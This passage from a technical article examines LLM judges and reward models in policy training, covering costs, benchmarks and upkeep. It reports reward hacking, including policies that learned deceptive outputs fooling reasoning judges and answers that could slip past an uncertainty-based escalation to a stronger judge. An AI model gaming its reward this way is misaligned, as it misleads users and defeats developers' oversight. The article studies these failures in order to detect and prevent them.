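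Liu, Yu and colleagues conclude that a judge needs access to the reference judge's reasoning, and suggest that detailed supervision of the reasoning may be critical. The evidence also fits a less encouraging explanation. A judge that learns to reason like the reference may also pick up its weaknesses, so the same outputs would fool both. A judge trained on scores alone would have different weaknesses, and the reference judge would give low scores to answers that exploited them. If so, the policies trained with non-reasoning judges were not necessarily worse for users at the end of training, but their failure was easier to detect.

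The second explanation matters for methods that reward sound reasons. If a language model writes the reference reasons, a judge trained on them could learn the model's blind spots along with its skill.

### A dozen wrong verdicts

Average agreement also does not show where a judge's errors fall. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) studied policies that answered factual questions and could say "I don't know". When a judge rewarded a wrong answer, the policy memorised it for that one question, but a cluster of wrongly rejected answers did much more damage.

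One judge rejected eleven of the twelve correct training answers about the capitals of former states. The policy trained with it then refused 98% of new questions about such capitals. When Yue and Vance blocked "I don't know" as a response, the policy got 94% right, so it had not forgotten the capitals. To confirm the cause, they changed only those twelve verdicts by hand, which raised the refusal rate from 5% to 90%.

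Twelve verdicts would barely affect a judge's score on a large test. The policy's overall accuracy and rate of "I don't know" did not reveal the problem either. A developer would have had to check the capitals of former states as a separate category, and few would think to do that.

Yue and Vance also tried a reward that needs neither a judge nor labels. They sampled many answers from the untrained policy and rewarded the most common one. Training with this reward earned as much reward as training with an answer key, and the policy could still name the capitals. This method is an attractive substitute for a judge on factual questions, but it helps little with advice or fiction, where good answers can differ.

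### Checks against outside measures

A system can also exploit a judge without being trained on its scores. In *Insider Knowledge*, Dietz, Li and colleagues (2026) took a system that writes answers from retrieved documents and adapted it to suit an LLM judge. It achieved near-perfect scores when parts of the evaluation had leaked or were predictable. In reinforcement learning, a policy can exploit the judge without a leak because it gradually learns from the scores what the judge rewards.

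In *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects* (2026), researchers optimised a harness (the instructions and code around a language model) to produce hypotheses that an LLM judge would score highly. The hypotheses were about machine-learning experiments with known results, so the judge's scores could be compared with the truth. The judge's score rose, but the share of true hypotheses fell by 46–68%.

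Before the optimisation, the judge had looked reasonable. In 72 trial runs, its quality rating tended to be higher when more of the hypotheses were true (correlation 0.53). But its novelty rating tended to be higher when the hypotheses had a lower prior probability of being true (correlation −0.58). In a later check without the hypotheses' one-sentence justifications, the judge preferred the optimised sets in four of six comparisons, each time because of novelty. A second judge rated the optimised sets higher on novelty but lower on quality in all six comparisons, so the total score it gave them rose only slightly. These results come from one harness from one run, and the researchers present them only as a case study.

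Reward-model benchmarks and policy results can also diverge when the policy trains on fixed data. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) compared nine ways of choosing answer pairs for a preference dataset. It used each dataset to train a scalar reward model and, separately, a policy by DPO. The table shows the gains over the starting model for four of the methods.

| How the pairs were chosen | Gain on RewardBench 2 | Policy's average gain on four benchmarks |
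|---|---|---|
| DeltaQwen: a 32B model's answer always beats a 0.6B model's | 10.0 points | 13.7 points |
| InfoMax: the pair with the most uncertain outcome | 29.7 points | 1.6 points |
| Random | 27.8 points | 4.6 points |
| DeltaUCB: the pair with the largest plausible gap in quality | 33.9 points | 12.0 points |

InfoMax produced a much better reward model than DeltaQwen but a much worse policy. Across all nine methods, the correlation between reward model gains and policy gains is −0.05. Without DeltaQwen it rises to 0.78, so the benchmark predicted policy gains fairly well for the other eight. DeltaQwen's reward model probably did badly because its preference pairs always came from the same two models, which gave it little variety to learn from.

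The comparison shows that developers should test preference data for its intended use. It can't show that a reward model with a higher benchmark score trains a worse policy, because DPO doesn't use a reward model.

Preference Proxy Evaluations, the source of the PPE tests in the last section, trained policies using different reward models, collected human votes on the policies' answers, and looked for benchmark measures that predicted those votes. Simple accuracy on human preferences was among the better predictors, which is a good reason to use such a test when choosing between reward models. But these policies were also trained by DPO, on answers that the reward models had ranked in advance, so they could not adapt to a judge during training.

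Rewards from a language model don't always lead to hacking. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), a policy learned to rewrite search queries, with part of its reward based on a rubric derived from expert knowledge. A separate, unchanged model then wrote answers from the passages the queries found. Adding the rubric produced small but consistent gains of about one point out of 100 on three measures independent of the training judge, including the scores of two other judges. The set-up may have helped, since the policy wrote only the queries and the final evaluators read another model's answers.

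### What the reference judge can't say about people

Liu, Yu and colleagues used the reference judge as a substitute for human preferences. People could not have scored thousands of outputs at every stage of training, but without their ratings, the experiments do not show how much users would have liked the policies before the deceptive outputs appeared. A person reading the deceptive outputs would probably notice that something was wrong, as the researchers did. But people have weaknesses too, and a policy trained with a judge trained on human choices might learn to exploit those instead.

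The reference judge also applied one standard to every example, so the experiment doesn't show whether reasoning judges would keep their advantage when trained on noisy human labels that mix many people's standards.

Another reference judge might not have ranked the policies in the same way. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) had five LLM judges rank nine AI systems and compared their rankings with one based on human votes. The measure was Kendall's τ, which for nine systems is

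$$\tau=\frac{\text{pairs in the same order}-\text{pairs in the opposite order}}{36}$$

Two judges scored 0.889, two scored 0.667 and one scored 0.167, which correspond to 2, 6 and 15 of the 36 pairs in the wrong order if there were no ties. Two low-cost judges agreed with people more closely than Anthropic's larger Opus and Sonnet models did, so choosing a larger model would not have helped. A majority vote of all five judges scored 0.778, below the best individual judges. Nine systems are too few to tell whether the judges' errors were systematic, but the results make it risky to assume that a strong model's preferences match people's.

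People's standards can also change as the policy improves. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found that human raters cared most about coverage in early, weaker versions of a model, but focus became more important to them in later, stronger versions, so the developers periodically recalibrated their evaluation judge. In *LLM-Judge-as-a-System*, Dietz argues that comparing judges with a fixed set of human judgments stops being meaningful once other systems adapt to those judges. She wants people to take part in every evaluation cycle.

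### Accepting a new judge

A developer who replaces a judge can't accept the new one on a benchmark score alone. The survey *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) warns that high scores may not predict gains in training. Benchmarks can still help eliminate weak candidates. In Liu, Yu and colleagues' experiments, higher agreement went with better results when they changed only a judge's size or the amount of reasoning it used. Agreement was a poor guide when the judges had been trained in different ways, and developers often want to compare such judges.

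The remaining candidates need a trial in policy training, but a short trial could easily mislead. The Llama policy's deceptive strategy seems to have become dominant only after 700 steps or more, so a trial of 300 steps might have shown only steady improvement. The evaluator in the trial should not be the new judge or the model that labelled its training data. Even an evaluator from outside the training process may not be enough, as GPT-4.1's scores show. People should read a sample of the outputs, especially after a sudden rise in scores, and check length and refusal rates within separate categories. Those checks would have caught the 75-character answers, and also the missing capitals if the categories were narrow enough.

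A trial that ends in reward hacking may still produce a useful policy. The policies trained with non-reasoning judges improved before they declined, so a developer who had saved copies during training could go back to the best one. The training judge can't identify that copy, because the scores it gives keep rising after the policy starts to decline. A developer without a trustworthy reference judge would need people to compare the copies.

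## What it costs to run and test a judge

Training a policy with a judge shows more about the judge than a benchmark score does, but it costs far more. Liu, Yu and colleagues, whose policies learned to deceive when trained with reasoning judges, describe their hardware in enough detail to work out the cost. They used Nvidia A100s, which are data-centre graphics processors (GPUs). One A100 running for one hour is a GPU-hour.

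### The bill for one judge

Fine-tuning a reasoning judge took two or three passes, each about 10 hours on 8 GPUs. Reinforcement learning then took about 20 hours per 100 steps on 32 GPUs and produced the best judges after 100 to 200 steps. A full policy training run took about 120 hours on 64 GPUs, half of which only hosted the judge.

| Stage | GPUs × hours | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning the judge | 8 × 20–30 | 160–240 |
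| Reinforcement learning for the judge | 32 × 20–40 | 640–1,280 |
| Policy run: training the policy | 32 × 120 | 3,840 |
| Policy run: hosting the judge | 32 × 120 | 3,840 |

One policy run takes 7,680 GPU-hours, five to ten times as many as training the judge. The team tested each of its main judges on three policies, or about 23,000 GPU-hours per judge if every run finished.

The benchmark test, by contrast, needed only 738 judgments. On the usual reading of the team's settings, each step of policy training had 1,024 prompts with eight answers each, so the judge scored about 9.8 million answers over 1,200 steps. The 300-step trial considered earlier would require a quarter as many.

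The table does not include labelling. If the reference judge generated as many tokens per example as the smaller judge trained to imitate it, about 980, then labelling the 164,000 training examples took about 160 million tokens. This is less than 2% of what the smaller judge would generate in one policy run, although each token from the larger reference judge takes more compute. The table also excludes the reference judge's repeated scoring of the policies, the preliminary experiments and any failed runs. Failed runs may well be the largest omission, since each completed one adds 7,680 GPU-hours.

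### Longer reasoning

The length of the judge's reasoning greatly affects the hosting bill. The table adds token counts to the agreement figures given earlier for Liu, Yu and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter judges. The last column, which is not in the paper, is the average length multiplied by 9.8 million answers.

| Reasoning effort | Tokens per judgment | Agreement with the reference | Tokens per policy run |
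|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 43 | 79.88 | 0.4 billion |
| Medium | 200 | 85.99 | 2.0 billion |
| High | 982 | 89.34 | 9.6 billion |

Going from low to medium effort adds 157 tokens and 6.11 points of agreement. Going from medium to high adds another 781 tokens but only 3.35 points. High effort doesn't seem worth the extra tokens for agreement alone, but it also led to the highest-scoring policies.

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) question whether the reasoning is worth the compute at all. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, they trained judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to compare short stories. Some judges reasoned before each verdict, and others gave only a letter. A 32-billion-parameter judge, fine-tuned on Reddit votes, supplied the labels and later rated the policies.

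The reasoning judges agreed with this reference more often at every size, but the letter-only judges trained the better policy in seven of eight matched settings. Policies trained with the letter-only judges led by an average of 126 Elo points at their peaks, which corresponds to winning about 67% of comparisons.

The two studies trained their reasoning judges differently, which may explain why this result seems to contradict that of Liu, Yu and colleagues. Raychev and colleagues used only reinforcement learning, because their reference judge wrote no reasons to imitate. Liu, Yu and colleagues' judges also failed when trained that way. A developer may be wasting money on long reasoning if the judge had no good examples of it to learn from.

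The advantage of the letter-only judges is uncertain. The reference judge also answers with a single letter, so it may share some of their preferences. When a different model compared the best stories from two of the settings, the letter-only side won 42 of 80 comparisons, close to even.

Raychev and colleagues also found that a reasoning judge trained for 250 steps produced a better policy than one trained for 300, even though the 250-step judge was less accurate (79.2% against 82.3%). Stopping at 250 steps saves a sixth of the judge's training. But the only way to find that point was to train a policy with each candidate judge, and policy runs are the expensive part.

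### Pairwise judging

A pointwise judge needs eight critiques to score eight answers. To compare every pair, a pairwise judge needs

$$\binom{8}{2}=\frac{8\times7}{2}=28$$

critiques, or 3.5 times as many. Liu, Yu and colleagues report that policy training took roughly six times as long on the same hardware, which would turn 7,680 GPU-hours into about 46,000. The rest of the increase could come from longer prompts, since each contains two answers, or from judging every pair in both orders, which would take 56 critiques.

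*Think-RM* (2025) gives some idea of how much spending on a generative judge can improve a policy. Its policies trained with pairwise generative judges had length-corrected win rates of 31.6–31.9%, compared with 27.5% for a policy trained with a pointwise scalar model. Judges with extended reasoning did no better on this measure than judges with ordinary critiques. The gain of about four points is useful, but pairwise judging may account for only part of it, because the judges were also generative rather than scalar.

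### Voting

Voting over several critiques multiplies the compute needed again. DeepSeek-GRM, the judge that writes its own principles, votes by adding up the scores from its critiques. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports its average performance across four benchmarks with different numbers of critiques.

| Critiques per case | Average score |
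|---|---|
| 1, always choosing the most probable next token | 69.9 |
| 1, sampled at random | 67.9 |
| 8, sampled | 70.6 |
| 32, sampled | 71.0 |
| 8, sampled, with the weaker half discarded | 72.0 |
| 32, sampled, with the weaker half discarded | 72.8 |

Taking 32 votes adds 1.1 points to the 69.9 that a judge scores with a single critique written by choosing the most probable tokens, and it requires generating 32 times as many critiques. Liu, Wang and colleagues report a gain of 3.1 points because they compare the 32 votes with a single randomly sampled critique. A developer who could run only one critique would choose the most probable tokens instead of sampling at random, so the 1.1-point gain is the more relevant one.

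Filtering critiques is more efficient than generating more of them. An additional scalar model rates the critiques and discards the weaker half before the vote. With this filter, eight critiques give better results than 32 without it.

On RewardBench, 32 votes from the 27-billion-parameter judge roughly matched a single critique from the 671-billion-parameter version. Using the smaller judge saves memory but not necessarily computation, because it writes 32 critiques, while the larger model uses only a fraction of its parameters for each token.

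Raychev and colleagues tried voting over 5 and 16 critiques with their reasoning judges. The gains were modest, and the team went back to a single critique for policy training because of the cost.

### A scalar model's single pass

A scalar reward model avoids most of these costs. It processes all the tokens of the prompt and answer in one parallel pass, while a generative judge processes the same text and then needs another pass for every token it writes. Repeating the scalar model's pass gives the same score, so voting over several runs would not change the result.

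Liu, Wang and colleagues trained a scalar model on the same base as DeepSeek-GRM, with as much of the same data as its design allowed. Its average was 68.6, compared with 69.9 for the generative judge with one critique. The averages conceal large differences:

| Benchmark | Scalar | Generative, 1 critique | Generative, 32 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 81.7 | 86.0 | 88.5 |
| PPE Preference | 68.3 | 64.7 | 65.3 |
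| PPE Correctness | 66.7 | 59.8 | 60.4 |
| RMB | 57.9 | 69.0 | 69.0 |

The generative judge, even when it combined 32 of its own votes, scored below the scalar model's single pass on the two PPE tests, which use human votes and checkable answers. It scored higher than the scalar model on RewardBench and RMB, but RMB's labels come partly from GPT-4's ratings. Developers should therefore choose between the two designs based on which kind of test resembles their intended use.

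*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* found that scalar models outperformed generative judges at 7 to 8 billion parameters. Scalar models gained little even at 70 billion, while generative judges improved substantially between 7 and 32 billion. These results suggest that a developer may have to pay for a larger generative judge, as well as for its critiques, before it outperforms a scalar model.

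Shopee, an online shopping company, got better results from a small generative judge. In *Each Prompt Matters* (2025), its 8-billion-parameter judge scored 83.8% on the company's own evaluation set, compared with 64.3% for the scalar model of the same size from its previous system. Different training data may explain much of the 19.5-point gap, but a gap that large would justify a good deal of extra computation.

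### Calling a strong judge only when needed

Developers can also combine the two designs, using a scalar model for most comparisons and a strong judge for the rest. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model to read two answers and output a preference score together with a measure of its own uncertainty:

$$u=\sqrt{1+\lambda\,\phi^{\top}\Sigma\,\phi}$$

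Here φ is a list of numbers that represents the pair, Σ is larger in directions that the training data covered poorly, and λ is a scaling factor. The value of *u* rises as a pair becomes less like those in training. If *u* passes a threshold, the pair goes to DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model. A familiar pair whose answers are about equally good stays with the small model, since a stronger judge would probably add little.

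The table gives accuracy when the system sends the most uncertain pairs to R1 and when it sends the same number at random.

| Share sent to R1 | RewardBench: uncertain | RewardBench: random | RM-Bench: uncertain | RM-Bench: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.3% | 87.3% | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| 9–11% | 89.2% | 87.5% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| 24–27% | 90.6% | 88.2% | 76.6% | 73.5% |
| 43–44% | 91.6% | 89.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% |
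| All | 92.3% | 92.3% | 88.1% | 88.1% |

With fewer than half of the calls to R1, the system gets 86% of R1's advantage on RewardBench and 69% on RM-Bench. Running time falls slightly less than the number of calls, because the uncertain pairs are harder and take R1 longer. On RewardBench, the run took 609 seconds with 42.5% of pairs sent to R1, compared with 1,113 seconds with all of them sent and 107 with none. These times depend heavily on the set-up. The remote service accepted 200 requests a minute, so sending all 2,985 RewardBench pairs needed about 15 minutes however fast R1 was.

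In policy training, the benefit of using R1 was small. With 18.3% of comparisons sent to R1, the policy won 29.8% of its comparisons on Arena-Hard, up from 28.1% with the small model alone. Sending a similar number of randomly chosen comparisons to R1 gave 28.5%. Xu, Lu and colleagues report no policy trained with R1 judging every pair, so it is unclear how much larger the gain could have been.

The method fails when the small model is wrong about a pair that looks familiar. On the RM-Bench pairs where the wrong answer is more attractively styled, accuracy was 65.3% with 44% of the calls to R1, compared with 78.9% when R1 judged every pair. A policy could learn to write answers that the small model confidently overrates, and those answers would never be sent to R1. Costs may also rise during training, because a policy that drifts away from familiar answers should trigger more calls.

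### Turning criteria into programs

A language model can also write its judging criteria as code once, so that judging needs no further calls to the model. In *Codifying the Judge*, Huang, Qiu and Sala (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 ten rubrics and a few examples from a dataset, and had it write 80 short Python programs. Each program scores an answer on features that code can measure, such as whether its sentences stay on the same topic. The system tests the programs on 500 labelled pairs, keeps the most accurate, and combines their verdicts, giving more weight to programs that seem reliable.

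Across five datasets, the programs chose the labelled answer 78.11% of the time, about as often as a 13-billion-parameter language model, and ran 47 times faster. GPT-5 in its thinking mode reached 85.72%. When the system used a 7-billion-parameter model for pairs on which the programs disagreed, accuracy rose to 82.20%, at about twice the speed of using that model for every pair.

The claim of 50 times lower cost comes from another experiment, in which Huang, Qiu and Sala relabelled 20,000 pairs from each of two datasets and trained a small scalar reward model on the results.

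| Dataset | Labels from | API cost | Accuracy on the same dataset | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prometheus | GPT-4 | $363.97 | 97.23% | 52.23% |
| Prometheus | Programs | $7.21 | 92.20% | 55.83% |
| JudgeLM | GPT-4 | $296.37 | 90.24% | 57.52% |
| JudgeLM | Programs | $6.49 | 82.79% | 61.57% |

The programs cost the same however many pairs they label, so the saving grows with the dataset. But the 50-fold difference in cost depends on GPT-4's price. If a newer model produced equally good labels at a tenth of that price, the programs would be only five times cheaper.

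The programs lost 5 to 7 points on the original datasets. They gained about 4 points on RewardBench, but all four scores there are poor, at most 12 points above guessing. The experiment shows that programs can compete with GPT-4's labels for training a weak reward model, but not that they could produce a good one.

For the ocean prompt, a program could count the names in a list, which the untrained judge failed to do. But it couldn't tell whether an animal lives in the ocean unless its code included a list of marine animals. An advantage of programs is that people can read and edit them. After a coding agent removed the bonuses for bullet points and numbered lists, added formatting changed the verdict in 13.74% of cases, down from 23.13%. However, the more heavily formatted answer then won slightly more often (53.28%, up from 48.92%), so even a judge with readable code needs retesting after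 a repair.

### Comparing fewer pairs

With 16 answers per prompt, comparing every pair takes 120 judgments. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), a report from NVIDIA, calls this prohibitively expensive. The judge it describes has 235 billion parameters and reasons before each verdict. The developers therefore arrange the answers in a circle and compare each one only with the next, which takes 16 judgments. Each answer appears once in first position and once in second, which evens out position bias. Its reward is the average of its two scores.

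An answer's reward then depends partly on its neighbours. If only wins counted, the second-best answer would lose a match whenever it was next to the best one, which happens in 2 of 15 random arrangements. The judge reduces this problem by also scoring each answer's helpfulness from 1 to 5, so a good answer can lose a match and still earn a high reward.

NVIDIA's later reports use different schemes. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) returned to comparing all pairs to get a high-quality training signal, and based its judge on the same 235-billion-parameter model. In October, *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) replaced the circle with comparisons against one fixed answer per prompt, written by Google's Gemma 4 31B. This gives every answer the same opponent and, like the circle, takes one comparison per answer. The choice of opponent can affect which answers earn the most reward, as the sky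 example showed. Also, once the policy beats the fixed answer every time, a simple win or loss no longer distinguishes between its answers. The Nemotron judge reduces this risk by averaging its scores on several criteria.

Answers can also be compared in a knockout tournament, which *IRPM* (2026) estimates takes roughly *n* log *n* comparisons for *n* answers, compared with *n*² for all pairs. *GenSelect* (2025) notes that a knockout saves computation but adds delay, since each round has to wait for the one before. *IRPM* itself trains the judge by comparing groups of critiques of the better and worse answers. The judge can then score single answers, so policy training needs no comparisons.

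The policy's training method also affects the number of verdicts needed. Raychev and colleagues used an online version of DPO that samples two answers per prompt, and their judge compared each pair in both orders. At 192 prompts per step, 460 steps take about 177,000 verdicts, compared with 9.8 million in the GRPO runs of Liu, Yu and colleagues. Online DPO also trains the policy on far fewer answers, so the two totals don't represent equal amounts of training.

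### Whether cheaper tokens pay for longer reasoning

Lower token prices reduce the cost of running a judge only if its critiques don't grow enough to offset the savings. A critique that grows from 43 to 982 tokens is 23 times longer, so the price per token would have to fall by 96% to cancel the increase. For growth from 200 to 982 tokens, the price would have to fall by 80%. The total bill rises somewhat less steeply, because the cost of reading the prompt and the answer stays the same.

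The 2026 papers don't show which side is winning. Liu, Yu and colleagues report hardware, hours and tokens but not prices, and the prices Huang, Qiu and Sala report are for labels from GPT-4, a 2023 model. At about 1.8 cents per label on the Prometheus data, 9.8 million judgments would cost about $179,000. Their paper, from late September, still calls the cost of judging millions of samples with GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5 prohibitive.

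Speed can be a tighter limit than price. GPT-5 in thinking mode judged 0.10 pairs per second in Huang, Qiu and Sala's tests. At that rate, 20,000 labels would take more than two days, and a policy training run with millions of judgments would be impractical without many more parallel requests.

Developers have reason to shorten a judge's reasoning even if tokens become cheaper, because doing so can speed up training. For *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning*, NVIDIA trained its judge with a penalty on reasoning length and ran it with a technique that predicts several tokens at once. NVIDIA reports that this made training substantially faster, but gives no figure for the speed-up or any loss of accuracy.

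A judge can also make the policy more expensive to run. In *Nemotron 3 Nano*, the judge was given only the final answer, but the policy's reasoning grew rapidly during training because longer reasoning helped it earn higher rewards. NVIDIA added a bonus for answers that were shorter than others to the same prompt, which cut verbosity by 30% without lowering accuracy. A comparison between two judges should therefore count the tokens generated by both the policy and the judge.

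## What it takes to keep a judge up to date

DeShong and colleagues write that a chosen model or judge can go out of date within months, so they recommend a repeatable selection procedure rather than a particular judge. How much of the pipeline a team has to repeat depends on what has changed.

### Five reasons for an update

| Event | Old labels that stay valid | What the developer has to repeat |
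|---|---|---|
| The policy's answers move away from the training data | All of them, but they cover the wrong answers | New answer pairs, labels, critiques, judge training and tests |
| The policy exploits a weakness | All except those that reward the exploit | Examples of the exploit, judge training, tests and part of the policy run |
| The standard of quality changes | Only those the change doesn't affect | Guidelines, labels, critiques, judge training and the test set itself |
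| A provider retires the underlying model | All of them | Prompt tuning or judge training, and tests |
| The developer adds a domain | All of them | Guidelines, pairs, labels, critiques and a test set for the new domain, then judge training and tests in every domain |

In the ocean example, the judge learned from a pair in which one answer miscounted. After some training, the policy may always name exactly two species, and its answers may differ only in whether both live in the ocean. The old label is still correct, but it doesn't help the judge tell these new answers apart.

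An exploit also damages the policy, which has already learned to use it. Suppose the policy starts using an exploit at step 700 of a 1,200-step run and someone notices at step 1,000. The developer can return to a saved copy from step 700, but loses 300 steps of training, a quarter of the run, as well as the time needed to repair the judge.

Correct labels can become wrong when the standard changes. If the developers decide that the assistant should always answer in full sentences, "Dolphin and shark" breaks one rule and the sentence with three animals breaks another, so someone has to decide which rule matters more. Suppose the change reverses 10% of the old labels. If those errors were random, each label would be worth 64% of a clean one, by the noise formula given earlier. But the errors are all in cases where the standard changed, so the old data would teach the judge the old standard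 in those cases. The test set has the same errors, so the judge would score well for repeating them. If the labels come with written reasons, the developer can search for those that relied on the changed criterion. Otherwise, someone has to reread every pair.

Retirement mainly affects judges that developers access through a provider's service, since anyone with a copy of an open model's weights can keep using it. *Evaluate and Gate a Lending Agent with Cortex Agent Evaluations*, a guide from the data company Snowflake, recommends pinning the judge version, which fixes the model, prompt and rubric together. This prevents unnoticed changes, but only while the provider keeps the model running. In the guide's 40-question example, average scores moved by up to 0.03 between identical runs, so a shift of that size after a change of model may be noise.

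Adding a new domain means testing the judge in the old ones too, because training on new data can make it worse elsewhere, as Sun and colleagues found with mathematics.

### Repairs during training

Meta's 2023 report on its Llama 2 models describes an early routine for keeping reward models current. Meta collected human preferences in weekly batches. Before each new round of policy training, it gathered comparisons between answers from the latest version of the policy. Over five rounds, Meta maintained two scalar reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety.

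A schedule of this kind assumes that the judge will stay reliable until the end of a round. *MiniMax-M1* (2025), a report from the Chinese developer MiniMax, describes a generative reward model that often didn't, because it favoured long answers. Before policy training, MiniMax tried to remove this bias by using training data of more varied length and quality, adding adversarial examples, and changing the model's architecture. These measures often failed once reinforcement learning began.

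MiniMax therefore monitored length bias throughout training and recalibrated the judge as soon as the policy's outputs began to grow longer without getting better. It also reshaped, clipped and normalised the training signal to limit the bias's effect on the policy. MetaRM, the auxiliary model discussed earlier, takes recalibration further, with an update at every step.

Length is easy to monitor because a program can count words. But longer answers to hard problems may be better, so someone still has to decide whether a rise in length is a fault. The deceptive outputs in Liu, Yu and colleagues' experiments would have been much harder to monitor, because no simple count reveals them and the scores were rising.

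Developers can sometimes correct a known bias without touching the judge at all. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024) treats a reward as the sum of a calibrated reward and a bias,

$$r_\theta(x)=r^{*}_\theta(x)+b_c\big(c(x)\big)$$

where *x* is a prompt with its answer and *c(x)* is a characteristic such as length. The method estimates how much of the difference between two rewards comes from the bias and subtracts it. Suppose a long answer scores 5.0 and a short one 4.6, and the estimate is that the extra length alone is worth 0.6. The corrected margin is 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, so the short answer wins.

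Correcting a judge's scores for a characteristic such as length requires no new labels or retraining. But the developer must know which characteristic to correct for, and a crude estimate of length's effect could also remove credit for useful detail that takes more words.

### When the raters' instructions change

Changes to the standard are harder to see from outside, but some reporting covers how often they happen. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), an investigation for the news site 404 Media, describes hundreds of contractors who read real ChatGPT conversations for OpenAI. They summarise what the user wanted, then rate and critique several answers. Their instructions cover style and character as well as accuracy. For example, ChatGPT should flatter users less and should not present itself as human.

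One contractor said that the guidelines change often and that some of their requirements are hard to reconcile, according to the Vietnamese newspaper Báo Gia Lai, which relays 404 Media's findings. Ratings from before and after such a change can disagree even if no rater made a mistake. For example, a label from before the guidelines covered flattery may well favour the flattering answer. Unless each record includes the version of the guidelines, the version becomes another hidden context, like the mixed instructions in Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data.

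Standards also change when no one rewrites the guidelines. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues studied nine practitioners who were building automatic evaluators. They needed criteria to grade outputs, but grading changed their idea of what the criteria should be. The paper calls this *criteria drift*. The first hundred labels in a batch may therefore follow a different standard from the last hundred, even if one careful person made them all.

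One defence is to agree on the standard before building the reference set. Netflix did this for a judge of its show synopses, according to sysdesign-wiki's *Evaluating Netflix Show Synopses with LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026). Its writers first went through eight calibration rounds of about 50 synopses each, roughly 400 in total, to agree on what the rubric meant. They then built the reference set of about 600. Their agreement is based on the outputs people have seen so far, and a better model may produce outputs that raise new questions.

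### Netflix's weekly check

Netflix has also published the most detailed account of what happens to a judge after deployment. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes one-sentence reasons for recommending a title, such as that it resembles something the member has watched. In trials, the system produced hundreds of thousands of these a week, far too many for people to read.

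The company's writing experts decide what counts as a good explanation. They write the guidelines for human raters, which are also the judge's starting rubric. The judge checks each explanation against three essential criteria and returns a pass or fail with a reason. If an explanation fails, the generator tries again with the reason in its prompt, up to three times. The system drops any explanation that still fails.

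Each week during the trials, the team drew about 300 explanations for people to rate. The sample included ones that had passed at once, ones that had passed after revision and ones that the system had dropped, with extra weight on new titles. At least three raters judged each explanation, and the majority decided the correct label. The team then scored the judge and every individual rater against those labels, and required

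$$M(J)\ge \mathrm{mean}\big(M(H)\big)-2\,\mathrm{sd}\big(M(H)\big)$$

where *M(J)* is the judge's score on some measure, such as the share of bad explanations it rejects, and *M(H)* is the set of raters' scores on the same measure. If three raters score 94%, 90% and 86%, the standard deviation is 4 points and the judge needs at least 82%. If they score 91%, 90% and 89%, it needs 88%. A week of difficult cases therefore doesn't count against the judge so long as people find them difficult too.

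The comparison slightly disadvantages the judge, because each rater's own vote counts toward the majority. If three raters and a judge are each right 90% of the time and make unrelated mistakes, a rater matches the majority in 91% of cases and the judge in only 88%. Careless raters make the comparison more lenient. If one rater drops to 70% while the other two score 91%, the judge's minimum falls to about 60%, and a serious decline in the judge could go unnoticed.

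Rater quality is also a practical problem. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reports that contractors on OpenAI projects were fired for using language models to do their work. Another contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, admitted to choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst. These accounts come from a few anonymous people and don't show how common the problem is. But a rater who copies a language model's verdict doesn't provide an independent check on an LLM judge. The companies employ other contractors to review the raters' work and forbid these reviewers to use AI or AI-detection tools, so checking the ratings requires more human labour.

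If Netflix's judge falls below the minimum on any measure, the team re-tunes it by rewriting the rubric using the enlarged set of human labels. The model's weights don't change. According to FORSMILE's *NetflixのAI審査員（LLM-as-a-Judge）* (2026), a Japanese summary of Netflix's engineering post of 14 October 2026, a staff member must read and approve the revised rubric before it takes effect. The team keeps the old version so that it can switch back.

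No alert occurred during the five-week trial, so the re-tuning procedure has yet to run on a live system. Kong and colleagues note that all their experiments lasted months, not years. The case is better evidence of the work monitoring requires than of how well re-tuning holds up over time.

The raters found problems that the measures had missed. Some explanations met every criterion and still read oddly. Others compared two stand-up specials that had the same tags but came from very different cultural settings. FORSMILE adds that a vague adjective such as "exciting" could be enough to satisfy a criterion. When a problem recurred, the experts revised the guidelines, which changed the raters' instructions and gave the judge a new starting rubric. This is efficient, but any flaw in the guidelines affects both the raters and the judge, so their agreement can't reveal it.

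Other published routines are similar. In Dropbox's *A practical blueprint for evaluating conversational AI at scale*, engineers labelled a sample by hand every few weeks and changed either the prompt or the underlying model when the judge had drifted. The practitioner guide *Using LLM-as-a-Judge For Evaluation*, from hamel.dev, recommends refining a judge's prompt until the judge agrees acceptably with a domain expert, then repeating the process after any material change.

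All of these judges check finished outputs. Netflix's generator gets at most four attempts at an explanation, so if the judge wrongly passes 5% of bad explanations, a generator that writes only bad ones would get one through about 19% of the time. A policy in training gets millions of attempts and learns from each success. Kong and colleagues list using their judge as a reward model as future work. A weekly check would probably be too slow for that, since a whole policy run can take only five days.

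### What a year of updates costs

The yearly cost of upkeep can be written as

$$C=n\left[\sum_{d=1}^{D}\big(L_d+A_d\big)+R+T\right]$$

where *n* is the number of updates a year, *D* the number of domains, *L_d* the cost of new labels in domain *d*, *A_d* the cost of auditing the judge there, *R* the cost of retraining the judge, and *T* the cost of a test run with a policy.

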